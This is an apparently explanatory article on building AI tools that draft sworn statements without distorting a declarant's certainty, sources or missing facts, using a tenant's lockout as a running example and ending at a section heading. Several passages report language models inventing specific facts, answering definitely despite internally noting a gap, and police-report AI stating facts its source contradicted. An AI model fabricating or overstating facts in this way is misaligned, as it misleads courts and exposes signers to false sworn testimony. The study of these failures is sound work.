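Some evidence supports storing hedges separately rather than in a paragraph of notes. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when a model condenses notes for later use, as many AI systems do with long conversations. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the same doubt either on a separate, labelled line or in brackets after the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30% of the time when it was labelled and 14% when it was in brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%.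 Making the bracketed note longer did not help.

These were harsh conditions, with eight notes squeezed into as few as 12 words, so we can infer little from the rates about drafting an affidavit. The labelled version also often lost the doubt, which is a good reason to keep the full account and not rely on condensed notes. Kwon's labels were further limited for testimony because they sorted certainty into categories such as "hedged" and "unverified". The tenant's list should hold her actual words, since "hedged" could stand for either "around six" or "I think".

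### Doubt the declarant never expressed

A tool designed to avoid overstating certainty may start to understate it. Belem and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 made radiology sentences less certain about 20% of the time, more often than it made them more certain. When they told the models to preserve certainty, the overall tendency to exaggerate nearly disappeared in scientific paraphrases, but mainly because overstatements and understatements came closer to balancing, and many individual sentences were still wrong.

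An AI might change "My key didn't work" to "My key did not appear to work," the kind of cautious wording lawyers often use. But the tenant tried the key herself and has no doubt about what happened. With the new wording, the landlord's lawyer could ask whether she was sure she had used the right key. "I believe that my pills were inside" causes the same problem, because it invites someone to ask whether she had checked.

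The word "none" in the list guards against this. It tells the tool that the absence of a hedge is also something to preserve.

Added doubt can even make a sworn statement false. Suppose the tenant remembers a text warning her to leave, but the draft says, "I do not recall receiving any warning." If she signs it knowing that she does remember, the cautious wording won't protect her. According to U.S. Department of Justice guidance, prosecutors can charge a witness with perjury for falsely claiming not to remember, but they must prove that she once knew the fact and still remembered it when she testified. In *Behrle v. United States*, a 1938 appeal, the court similarly required the prosecutor to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a witness who answered "I don't remember" did remember. That is hard to prove, but a detailed account of the warning in the tool's log, dated a few days earlier,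 would help the prosecutor.

### Do hedges make a statement look weak?

Hedges can make a careful declarant less convincing than a careless one, so lawyers have an understandable reason to remove them. If the landlord states flatly that the tenant got home at 5:30 and she writes "around six, maybe a bit later", a busy judge may find his account more convincing. At a hearing before trial, where cross-examination needs permission, his confidence may go untested.

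Keeping the declarant's hedges makes her unhedged sentences more useful. This is a better reason to keep them than the usual one, that false precision is exposed under questioning, because it also applies at a hearing where nobody asks questions. The tenant's statement has two hedges about minor points and none about the key or the pills. A judge can see that she separates what she knows from what she doesn't, and so has more reason to trust her when she is definite. If the drafter makes every sentence equally firm, the judge can no longer see which parts she was sure of.

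Her lawyer can also strengthen the evidence without changing her words. If she rang a friend from the landing, the call log may show when. The statement could keep "around six, maybe a bit later" and add, "My phone shows that I rang my friend at 6:24, after I had tried the key." The lawyer can put the call log in evidence and argue from it that she got home before 6:24, while she swears only to the time she remembers.

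## Keeping how the declarant knows

How sure a declarant is of a fact is separate from how she knows it, so an AI tool can preserve her expressions of doubt and still leave out her sources. For example, the tenant may be certain that Dana mentioned a drill but unsure what time she herself got home, even though she only heard about the drill and knows about her return first-hand.

Secondhand facts also involve two people who can be unsure, the declarant and the source. "I think Dana said a drill" expresses the tenant's doubt about what she heard, while "Dana said she thought it was a drill" expresses Dana's doubt about what she saw.

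### Four sources of belief

For drafting, four categories of source are enough:

- Perceived: she saw, heard, felt, smelled or tasted it, or it was in her own mind, such as why she made a decision.
- Told: someone said it to her.
- Read: she got it from a document, message or screen.
- Inferred: she worked it out from other facts.

The tenant's account contains all four:

| What she said | Source | What to ask her |
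|---|---|---|
| "I got home around six, maybe a bit later" | Perceived | What helps her place the time |
| "My key didn't work" | Perceived | Nothing |
| "It worked that morning" | Perceived | When she last used it |
| "I think they changed the lock that day" | Inferred from the key | Whether anything else made her think so, and who "they" are |
| "Dana next door said she saw a man with a drill" | Told by Dana | When Dana told her, and where Dana saw the man |
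| "My pills were inside" | Perceived earlier, then inferred | Where she last saw them |
| "He'd texted me about the rent before" | Read | Which messages she means |

The pills are harder to classify because the tenant was locked out and couldn't see them. She presumably remembered leaving them there and inferred that nobody had moved them. If she says she left them by the kettle that morning, the draft can include that so the judge can see how she knows.

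### Personal knowledge in American courts

Federal Rule of Evidence 602 allows an ordinary witness to testify about something only if there is enough evidence to find that she has personal knowledge of it. Rule 56(c)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires affidavits and declarations at summary judgment to be based on personal knowledge, set out facts that would be admissible, and show that the declarant is competent to testify about them.

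A declarant has to show how she knows what she swears to. In *Ani-Deng v. Jeffboat, LLC*, Judge Posner (2015) gave no weight to an affidavit from a shipbuilder's former employee, who swore that a manager had been looking for a way to get rid of a welder. The former employee never explained how she had learned this. "Did he tell the affiant that?" Posner asked. He added that the court could have admitted that part of the affidavit if she had sworn that she overheard an official say he would get the welder fired because the welder was foreign.

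"Information and belief" is the legal label for facts a declarant has reason to believe but does not know personally. In Patterson v. County of Oneida, a 2004 race discrimination case published by Justia, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that statements made "on information and belief" do not satisfy the personal knowledge rule. The court also found it insufficient for one witness to swear that he was "personally aware of numerous instances" of white deputies avoiding suspension without giving specific facts. It treated his account of what other deputies had told him about their own cases as hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true.

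The label is proper in a verified complaint, because people often have to sue before they can learn all the facts. In New York's form of verification, which Sarji reproduces in *NY CPLR Rule 3021 Form of Affidavit of Verification*, the signer swears that the document is true to her own knowledge, except for matters alleged on information and belief, which she believes to be true. The tenant could use that label to allege that her landlord sent the man with the drill. But under *Patterson*, only the allegations she makes from personal knowledge can later serve as evidence against summary judgment.

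If nobody separates the allegations the declarant knows firsthand from the rest, the entire document can end up labeled "on information and belief." In a New York decision published by FindLaw, four commercial landlords sought possession after their tenants had failed to respond. Lawyers had verified every petition on information and belief, so nobody with personal knowledge had sworn to any of the allegations.

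A drafter can also make firsthand evidence look secondhand. In *SCR v. Warshawsky* (2009), the defendants had guaranteed a company's debts, and part of their defence depended on whether another lender had been paid. One of them swore, "To my knowledge, First Capital has not been paid in full." The trial judge treated this like a statement on information and belief and ruled against them. The appeals court reversed that part of the ruling because the witness, a former vice president of the company, had said he was fully familiar with the facts. It called the phrase "perhaps unfortunate" and suspected that someone else had drafted it.

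Honest attribution doesn't always make evidence admissible. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut struck a paragraph in which a woman reported that others had "confided in me" about being assaulted, because she was using their words to prove the assaults. For the same reason, "Dana told me she saw a man with a drill" probably could not prove at summary judgment that the man was there, so Dana would need to sign her own declaration.

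### Naming the source in England

English courts are more willing to hear what Dana said, provided that the tenant identifies her. Paragraph 18.2 of Practice Direction 32 requires a witness statement to indicate which parts come from the witness's own knowledge and which from information or belief, and to give the source of any information or belief. According to the Ministry of Justice, the court may refuse to admit a statement that does not comply, or refuse to allow the cost of preparing it.

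The rule protects the other side. In Masri (2011), one of the judgments collected in Civil Litigation Brief's *Giving the Source of Information and Belief in Witness Statements* (2021), the Court of Appeal explained that someone facing serious allegations must be able to investigate them. A witness should therefore name the person who gave her information, unless the case is exceptional. If the tenant names Dana, the landlord can ask Dana what she saw.

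The two judgments in Broomhead v National Westminster Bank show how much it can matter whether a witness names his sources. In 2020 the bank's solicitor wrote that he was "informed by the Bank", and the judge gave his evidence significantly less weight because he had named no individual. At the next hearing, the bank relied mainly on an in-house lawyer who had no firsthand knowledge either, but who said whom he had spoken to about each topic and how they knew. The judge accepted this, but gave no weight to information that a witness for the other side attributed to unnamed former employees.

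General wording at the start of a statement can't show how the declarant knows each fact. In Barclays Bank v Piper (1995), a solicitor tried to repair a defective affidavit with a second one, but it still didn't make clear which source had supplied which information. In Dar Al Arkan (2012), the judge complained that witnesses "routinely and inaccurately" claimed to have given their sources. A language model could easily add a similar claim to the tenant's statement because so many statements open with one.

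Practice Direction 57AC limits trial statements to what the witness personally recollects, but that can include some of what other people told her. Its appendix allows such evidence if it matters that the words were said, or if the party is relying on them as hearsay to prove that they were true. The landlord's texts may matter simply because he sent them as a warning, while Dana's remark matters mainly if it was true.

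### How "Dana said" becomes a fact

A drafter tidying the tenant's account might change "Dana next door said she saw a man with a drill" to "A man drilled out the lock." The new sentence is shorter and sounds like stronger evidence, but it leaves out Dana and adds that the man used the drill on the tenant's lock, which Dana did not claim to have seen. Because the sentence appears in the tenant's own statement with no other source, a reader will assume that the tenant watched him do it.

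In an American court, the sentence could be inadmissible because she has no personal knowledge of what happened. Her original sentence would have had a problem too, but her lawyer could have seen it and asked Dana for a declaration. Without Dana's name, the lawyer may not discover the problem until the landlord objects, when it could be too late to add evidence.

The rewrite also misstates how the tenant knows. She may honestly believe that the man drilled out the lock, and that belief would probably protect her from punishment. An accompanying sentence such as "All the facts in this statement are within my own knowledge" is harder to defend, because she knows that Dana told her about the man.

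Cross-examination could spread the damage to the parts of her statement that she knows firsthand. If the landlord's lawyer asks where she was standing when the man drilled out the lock, she will have to say that she wasn't there. The lawyer can then ask which other parts came from someone else, and she may have to defend even her account of the key, which she tried herself.

### A source field for every fact

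A source field is a separate entry, stored with each fact, that records how the declarant came to know it. The tool should fill it in during the interview, after the tenant has told her story freely, while she can still explain what she meant. If the source is unclear, the tool can ask, "How did you come to know that?" This question doesn't suggest an answer, whereas "Did you see that yourself?" might encourage her to claim more than she knows.

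A category alone isn't enough. The field also needs the details that would let someone check the fact:

| Source | What the field records | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Where she was and what she could see or hear, if it isn't obvious | "I saw", "I heard", or simply "My key didn't work" |
| Told | Who told her, when, and how that person knew | "Dana told me" |
| Read | The document and the relevant passage | "His text said" |
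| Inferred | The facts she reasoned from | "I concluded this because" |

The tool should add these phrases only where the tenant's own words don't already show how she knows something. "So I think" shows that she is drawing a conclusion, just as "I concluded this because" would, and it sounds like her.

Some information reaches the declarant through several people. In YXB v TNO (2015), a judge worked out that part of a solicitor's evidence had apparently come from an agent, who told a man, who then told the solicitor. If Dana had heard about the drill from her sister, the field would need to record both conversations, since "Dana told me there was a man with a drill" would suggest that Dana saw him.

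The field should record facts about the source, not a legal label, because courts classify the same source differently. In *Visser v. Packer Engineering Associates, Inc*, Judge Posner (1991) wrote that personal knowledge includes inferences if they are "grounded in observation or other first-hand personal experience". The tenant's conclusion about the lock has some grounding in what happened when she tried her key, although a jammed lock would explain that too. An English statement would be safer if it presented the conclusion as her belief and gave the reason. A tool that stored only "personal knowledge: yes" would lose the information needed for either approach.

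If the tenant's lawyer later changes "Dana told me she saw a man" to "I saw a man," the tool should block the edit and ask the tenant, "You said Dana told you about the man. What, if anything, did you see yourself?" If she says she passed him on the stairs, the tool can add that as a new, dated entry and keep what Dana said as a separate fact. The lawyer's approval is not enough to change the field, because the lawyer wasn't there.

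Checking the verb won't catch every mistake. "I saw that they had changed the lock" begins with a verb of perception but states a conclusion, because the tenant observed only that the key didn't work. The tool has to compare the whole claim with the field.

A source can also look exact and be false. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center, in which a plaintiff's 40-page declaration included what looked like word-for-word deposition quotes, with page and line numbers, but the quoted passages did not exist. For anything the tenant read, the tool should therefore copy the words from the stored document rather than let a language model reconstruct them.

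The tenant could also be wrong about her source. After talking to Dana for a week, she might picture the man so clearly that she believes she saw him. The tool can't detect this, but an early entry marked "told by Dana" would give her and her lawyer a reason to question the later memory.

### Hard cases

People know their date of birth only because someone told them or they read it on a document. Strictly, a source field should record this, but "My mother told me that I was born on 4 May" would look absurd in most statements. The tool can keep the source in its record and leave it out of the draft unless the date is disputed. If a case depended on the declarant's age, the draft would need to include who told her the date or which certificate she had seen.

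A text message can bring back a memory or just supply a fact. Suppose the tenant looks at her phone and says that the landlord texted on the Monday. If she now remembers reading the message at work, the source is her own perception, and the field should add that the message refreshed her memory. If she knows the day only from the screen, the source is the message. Her account may draw on both, and the draft should then separate them: "I remember getting his text at work. I know it was Monday from the date on my phone."

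Nobody can perceive another person's intention. In *Visser*, an employer fired a man nine months before his pension fully vested, and he lost most of it. Senior colleagues of his swore in affidavits that the employer had meant to deprive him of the pension. Judge Posner accepted that they worked closely enough with the employer to testify to what he knew about the pension, but called their account of his motive "amateur psychoanalysis". Judge Flaum and two other judges dissented on both the evidence and the standard for summary judgment.

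If the tenant had told her landlord that she kept her pills in the flat, she could also say so. That would be evidence that he knew about them, but not that he changed the lock to keep her from them. If he told her, "Now you'll have to pay," she could report his words and leave her lawyer to argue what he meant. She needs no such evidence for her own intentions, because she knows them firsthand.

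When a company officer speaks from records, the field for how she knows should be more precise than "works for the landlord". She may know firsthand how the company keeps its records and what an invoice says, but not whether the locksmith came. "Our records include a locksmith's invoice dated 3 March" is within her knowledge, but "The locksmith changed the lock on 3 March" probably isn't.

The officer's job title doesn't show how the officer knows the facts. New York Appellate Digest's *Summary Judgment Can Not Be Granted Based on Affidavit* describes a foreclosure case in which a lender relied on an affidavit from a "limited signing officer" who had no personal knowledge of the facts. After the lender dropped the case, the borrower sought summary judgment using the same papers. The affidavit could not support the borrower's motion either, even though nobody disputed the facts in it.

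## Leaving a gap where a fact was never supplied

Some facts have no source to record because the declarant never supplied them. The tenant gave no date for the evening she couldn't get in and no name for her landlord, and she knows about the man with the drill only from what Dana said. A placeholder, usually in square brackets, marks a missing fact in the draft: "On [date], I got home around six, maybe a bit later." It shows that the draft is unfinished, whereas a specific date such as "3 March 2026" would look complete even if nobody had asked her for it.

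### Four reasons for a blank

A bare "[date]" doesn't show why the date is missing. There are four possible reasons, and each needs different treatment:

| Reason | Example | What the tool should do | What the draft should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Nobody has asked the tenant what day it was | Ask her | "[date]" until she answers |
| Asked, but not known | She says she has no idea who the man with the drill was | Stop asking | "I have no idea who he was" |
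| Known, but withheld | She knows Dana's surname, but Dana is afraid of the landlord | Refer it to a lawyer | Nothing implying that she doesn't know it |
| Not applicable | A form has a box for a letting agent, and she rents directly from the landlord | Remove the blank | Usually nothing |

The tool should ask another question only when the first reason applies. If it asks again after "I don't know", the tenant may think she is expected to give a better answer and come up with one. If she skips a question, the tool can't tell which reason applies, so it should treat the question as still open.

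"I do not know the date" can be the right final text, because it is true and shows the judge that someone asked. If the landlord later produces an invoice dated 3 March, it will not contradict the declarant's statement, whereas a guess of 4 March would give his lawyer a discrepancy to use. A judge may still need a rough idea of when the event happened, so the tool could first ask, "What can you say about when it was?" An answer such as "a weekday, early in March" is more useful than a blank.

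The tenant has to say herself that she does not know the date. A tool that fills an empty field with "I do not know the date" without asking her has invented an answer, just as it would by writing "3 March". "I don't remember" may also be more accurate, since she presumably knew the date that evening. "I don't know" may be right for the man's identity, which she may never have known.

Mislabeling a gap is most dangerous when the witness knows the fact but has withheld it. If the draft says she doesn't know Dana's surname, she would be signing something she knows to be false. English courts normally expect a witness to name her source, so a lawyer needs to decide whether Dana's fear is a good enough reason to leave the name out.

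### Why models fill gaps

Language models often guess at facts they don't have, even when the user tells them not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, blame this partly on how developers score models. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, which are tests used to compare models. Nine gave credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" earned nothing, and the tenth gave it partial credit at most. Under the scoring used by the nine, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. Training a model to do well on such tests may teach it to guess. Kalai and colleagues add that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September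 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". The "3 March" in the tenant's draft fits that pattern.

They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be before it answers, and penalising mistakes to match. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect to score:

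*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a mistake is nine points, so a model that picked a birthday at random would lose almost nine points on average.

This is an argument about incentives, supported by mathematics and a review of existing tests. It doesn't show how much guessing would stop if the tests changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations: research suggesting that training on human ratings rewards answers that agree with the user, and a proof that no language model can be free of such errors on every input. None of these accounts gives a developer reason to expect a model to leave the tenant's date blank on its own.

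In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how often models decline to answer when they should. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A model could pass by saying it didn't know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. In their example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but never mentions the dog's weight.

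The researchers made some of the questions by taking ordinary maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, which removed the facts the model needed. This is close to asking a model to draft an affidavit from an account that gives no date. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse than the models they came from, with abstention falling by 24% on average. They often made up the missing information, and sometimes their reasoning included doubts but their final answer was still definite.

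Telling the models when not to answer helped without causing many unnecessary refusals, but the researchers doubted that it would fix the underlying problem. The scores are approximate because another language model did the grading, and it agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for models on sale in late 2026.

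*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to indicate this in their answers. A model may therefore be better at finding a gap than at leaving it blank. A drafting tool could have the model list the missing facts before it writes anything, then use ordinary software to keep those gaps blank.

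### Fields, references and the signing block

Document assembly programs fill in legal forms without guessing. In Docassemble, a free program for building guided legal interviews, the user's answers fill named fields in a template. If a value the template needs is missing, the program displays the question that would supply it. However, someone has to write the template in advance, and a fixed template is poorly suited to recounting the events of a particular evening.

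An AI drafting tool could combine these fields with more flexible prose. It would first create a field for each fact it expects to need, typed to accept a particular kind of answer, such as a date or a name. Each field would hold the declarant's answer, a link to where she gave it and, if the field is empty, the reason. The date field must accept "early March" and "I don't know", since a calendar that accepts only an exact day would force her to pick one.

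The language model would then write references to the fields instead of the facts themselves:

> On {date_home}, I got home around six, maybe a bit later. My key didn't work.

Ordinary software would replace {date_home} with her answer, or with "[date]" if she hadn't given one. The model wouldn't need to produce a date at all. For the three missing facts in the tenant's account, the result might be:

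| Field | Her recorded answer | What the software prints |
|---|---|---|
| Date, before anyone asks | None | "[date]" |
| Date, after the question | "I don't remember. A weekday, early in March." | "I don't remember the date. It was a weekday, early in March." |
| Man's identity | "No idea who he was" | "Dana next door told me she saw a man with a drill. I have no idea who he was." |
| Landlord's name | "It's on my tenancy agreement" | "[landlord's name]" until the tool has the agreement |

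The software can't insert every answer into the same sentence. If the declarant answers "I don't remember" when asked for a date, the statement would read "On I don't remember, I got home." The software needs a different sentence for each kind of answer, preferably one that uses the declarant's own words.

The model might also ignore the instruction and type "3 March" directly into the text. Software can search the draft for dates, names and amounts outside the fields and reject any it finds. It would have much more trouble catching an unsupported "knowingly", because the word has no recognizable format. Fields work well for short, specific details, but they don't stop a model from inventing a motive.

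The last safeguard is a check that prevents the declarant from signing while a question is still open. It should let her sign if she has answered that she doesn't know, has chosen to withhold the fact, or if the blank doesn't apply. If the tenant has a hearing the next morning and the tool won't accept her statement without a date, she will probably type one. Choosing "I don't know" should therefore take no more effort than entering a date, and deleting a placeholder should require her to give a reason.

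### The brackets in Draft One

Draft One is the most prominent product to use placeholders this way. It is made by Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and police body cameras. It transcribes audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer edits the report and, under Axon's default wording, confirms that it reflects their own recollection and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. This puts the officer in much the same position as a declarant with an AI draft.

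According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), the draft contains a bracketed [INSERT] statement where the audio lacks necessary information. The officer clicks on the statement and types the missing detail. If the officer tries to submit the report with any of these statements still in it, an error message appears. In *Reporting Live*, an interview about the product, Axon described the brackets as both a cue to add information and a proofreading check.

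Departments apparently can't turn off the brackets. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote that the AI "always produces" them, and Axon's guide lists no setting to disable them. Two other checks are optional. Draft One can insert absurd sentences that the officer must remove, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. It can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Records described in Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) show that departments almost uniformly turned such features off. A modest check that is always on may therefore be more useful than a stricter one that busy departments can disable.

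Officers can delete the brackets one at a time, however, and the digital rights group EFF points out that this is quick. If a department has turned on the minimum-change rule, replacing a bracket with new text counts towards the total but deleting it doesn't, which gives officers some reason to answer. A report with a deleted bracket looks the same whether the officer had nothing to add, didn't know or couldn't be bothered. Draft One doesn't keep its first drafts, so nobody can check later.

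The check may also fail in departments that copy the finished text into another company's records system instead of submitting it through Axon's. Axon's guide states that the planted errors block copying, but it doesn't mention a similar block for brackets. EFF also reports that Axon told a Colorado department about a bug that had, at least three times, let officers bypass safeguards against submitting unread reports.

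A larger problem is that a bracket appears only where the system detects a gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes 2025 tests at Carnegie Mellon University of three kinds of AI for writing police reports. In one assault case, the input stated that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. It should have inserted a bracket asking for the reason, but the invented refusal left no visible gap for an officer to fill. The memo doesn't name the products, so this may not have been Draft One.

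In a separate experiment, the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing planted errors. The officers missed many, including a false claim that a suspect was holding a knife. They were taking part in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better at work. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes officers who "fill in the blanks of a few facts" and submit the result as the official account. Brackets could lead officers to miss more errors if they assume that everything outside the brackets is correct.

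Studies of the finished reports don't settle whether the brackets help. The ACLU describes an experiment in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them written with Draft One, without knowing which were which. Their ratings of overall quality didn't reliably differ, but the AI reports seemed less accurate to them, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. According to Police Magazine, Axon's own study found Draft One equal or better, but it measured only completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, not accuracy.

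Brackets also don't help when the system misstates a fact it was given. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time*, describe an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that someone had threatened a woman's life. An officer who checked the body-camera footage said the woman had told police there were no threats.

### When the placeholder suggests the answer

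A placeholder can be as leading as a question. A sample traffic report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* contains "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]". This wording implies that the officer had a justification at the time, so an officer who just felt lenient may now think of a better reason and put it in the report. Another placeholder in the same sample, for "any additional actions taken after the warning was given", makes it easier to answer that there were none.

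For the tenant, "[date]" is safer than "[date landlord changed lock]", which implies that the landlord changed the lock. The words around the bracket also need checking, because "[name] drilled out the lock" implies that somebody drilled it out.

### Calculated dates and names in documents

The tool can sometimes work out a missing fact from something else the declarant said. Suppose the tenant doesn't remember the date but says it was the day after her landlord texted about the rent, and her phone shows that the text arrived on Monday 2 March 2026. Adding a day gives Tuesday 3 March. The arithmetic is certain, but the date still depends on her being right about "the day after". The draft should therefore show the steps:

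> It was the day after he texted me about the rent. His text is dated 2 March 2026, so I think it was 3 March.

The tool should ask the declarant whether she agrees before adding "I think", since the hedge would otherwise be the tool's own. If she said only "about a week before I started this statement", the tool shouldn't calculate a date, because counting back exactly seven days would make a vague answer precise.

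A document is usually a better source for a landlord's legal name than the tenant's memory, but copying that name into every sentence could change her evidence. Suppose the tenancy agreement names a company, Northgate Homes Ltd, and she knows the man who texts her about the rent only as Martin. If the tool replaces "he" with the name on the agreement, she will be swearing that Northgate Homes Ltd texted her. That may be the right legal conclusion if Martin works for the company, but she might not know whether he does. The tool needs one field for the landlord named in the agreement and another for the man who sent the texts.

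Even details that software fills in automatically need checking. Draft One starts a report with the date and time of the recording and the name of the person who made it, and Axon tells officers to check these details. If the tenant typed her account the morning after the lockout, the session date would be the wrong date for the lockout.

### Missing legal elements

A placeholder is riskiest when the missing fact is one the declarant needs in order to win. Suppose a tenant's claim would be stronger if her landlord knew about her medication, and the draft contains "[explain how your landlord knew about your medication]". The wording implies that he knew, so she might write that she must have mentioned it to him at some point.

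Prompts based on the type of case can still be useful. The COPS Office, part of the U.S. Department of Justice, reports that Axon and a competitor, Truleo, both use templates with prompts for each type of incident. For a domestic call, Truleo's software prompts the officer to document whether there are children, their names and birth dates, and any injuries. An officer can check those facts at the scene, but a tenant has no similar way to check what her landlord was thinking.

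A drafting tool should therefore keep legal elements out of the statement's blanks and put them on a separate list for the lawyer. It can ask the tenant a neutral question, such as whether she ever talked to anyone about what she kept in the flat. If she says no, the statement should not mention the landlord's knowledge, and the lawyer can decide whether to argue the point from other evidence or drop it.

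This doesn't help a tenant who has no lawyer to read the list. After locking her answer, the tool could tell her that the court may want to know whether the landlord knew about the pills, that her statement has no evidence about it, and that she should get advice if she can. The warning might tempt her to add something untrue, but the record will show that she added it afterward.

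## Marking where each sentence came from

A placeholder marks a fact that the draft lacks, but it can't deal with a word like "knowingly", which is in the draft and not in the tenant's account. A provenance label can. It is a mark on a sentence, or on one claim within a sentence, that shows where the claim came from. A sworn draft needs six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example | What the tool should do |
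|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The declarant's own words | "My key didn't work" | Nothing |
| Paraphrased | Her claim in other words | "My key would not work in the lock" | Offer her own wording instead |
| Taken from a document | A fact from a file, not from her memory | "The landlord is Northgate Homes Ltd" | Name the document in the sentence |
| Inferred | The drafter's conclusion from what she said | "I couldn't get to my pills" | Ask her an open question about it |
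| Standard legal wording | Formal text that would be the same in anyone's statement | "I declare under penalty of perjury" | Check it against the court's rules |
| Unsupported | Nothing in the record supports it | "knowingly" | Remove it, unless she can point to a passage the tool missed |

The "inferred" label is only for the drafter's conclusions. "I think they changed the lock that day" is labeled "quoted" because the tenant drew that conclusion herself and said so. The sentence's source field records that she worked it out from the key.

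Standard legal wording needs a narrow definition because it can contain factual claims. "All the facts in this statement are within my own knowledge" is a factual claim, even though it looks like a formality, and the tool should check it as it would any other.

### Why "written by AI" is a poor label

A label that showed only whether a person or a machine wrote each sentence would be simpler, but it would flag the AI's harmless rewording and miss unsupported claims the tenant added herself. For example, an AI can turn "My key didn't work" into "My key would not work in the lock" without changing what she claims. She can also copy "knowingly" from a sample affidavit online, with no idea what her landlord knew. If the AI had written the whole draft, every sentence would be marked, and she would soon stop noticing the marks.

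Draft One, the police report software, uses a disclosure that covers the report as a whole. In the default text, reproduced in the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), the officer acknowledges that the report "was generated using Draft One by Axon". According to EFF, no log shows which portions the software wrote and which the officer wrote. A drafting tool should keep such a log to help declarants whose courts want the AI-written parts identified. The log still wouldn't show whether anything the declarant said supports a given sentence.

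Approval shouldn't change a label either. If the tenant clicks "accept" on "knowingly", the word is still unsupported because she hasn't given any basis for it.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

A tool could assign the labels in five steps:

1. Split the draft into single claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
2. For each claim, find the passage in the locked account or in a document that comes closest to supporting it.
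3. Test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would also have to accept the claim.
4. Assign the label. A claim that fails the test is unsupported. A claim that passes is quoted, paraphrased, inferred or taken from a document, depending on how it relates to the passage. Set formal wording gets its own label.
5. Attach the passage, so that the declarant can click on a claim and see what it rests on, along with the question she was answering.

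Suppose the draft contains these two sentences:

> I returned to the property around 6 p.m., possibly a little later, and my key would not work in the lock. My pills were inside, and my landlord knew that I needed them.

The tool would find five claims in them:

| Claim | Closest passage in her account | Entailed? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She returned around 6 p.m., possibly a little later | "I got home around six, maybe a bit later" | Yes | Paraphrased |
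| Her key would not work in the lock | "My key didn't work" | Yes | Paraphrased |
| Her pills were inside | "My pills were inside" | Yes | Quoted |
| She needed the pills | "My pills were inside" | No | Unsupported |
| Her landlord knew that she needed them | "He'd texted me about the rent before" | No | Unsupported |

Only the first half of the second sentence comes from her account. A checker that judged the sentence as a whole might pass it because her account mentions the pills. For this reason, *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports from sources, measures its citations on single claims. The claim that she needed the pills is also easy to miss because it is only implied in the statement about what the landlord knew.

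Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give some evidence that splitting a claim into parts helps. Their commercial checker asks several AI models about each part and combines the answers. On one set of news summaries, it correctly judged 15 that one of those models got wrong when reading each summary whole. In eight of the 15, reading one sentence at a time isolated a single wrong detail.

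Careless splitting can also damage a claim. If "Dana told me she saw a man with a drill" becomes "There was a man with a drill", the check no longer covers who saw him. Replacing pronouns can cause errors too. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system for drafting long documents that replaces words like "he" and "they" with names before checking any claims, so that each claim makes sense alone. Doing this to the tenant's "they" would mean assuming she meant her landlord, which is one of the errors the check is supposed to find.

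Even an exact copy has to pass the third step, since a drafter can change a claim by cutting "so I think". In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on AI research systems, which gather web material and write reports with citations. In two of the systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the snippets copied from web pages failed because they had lost necessary context.

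Their method also uses software to confirm that each supporting passage the model picks out appears word for word in the source. This check is worth copying in a drafting tool because it would prevent the tool from showing the tenant a supporting quotation she hadn't given.

### Paraphrase or inference?

Paraphrases and inferences are the hardest to tell apart. "My key would not work in the lock" restates what the tenant said. "I was locked out" is arguably a restatement too, but it also draws a conclusion from the key not working.

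In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people label how sentences in summaries and answers related to their sources, as quotation, compression (summarising or paraphrasing), inference or other. The annotators agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.49 and 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, an older model, did best on quotations and worst on inferences. Even after a search had picked out likely source sentences, it labelled only 299 of 672 inferences correctly and mislabelled 311 as compression.

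In a sworn statement, labelling an inference as a paraphrase is worse than the reverse, because it makes the inference look like something the declarant said. The opposite mistake only leads to her being asked one unnecessary question. When it is unclear which label applies, the tool should use "inferred".

### What to do with an unsupported claim

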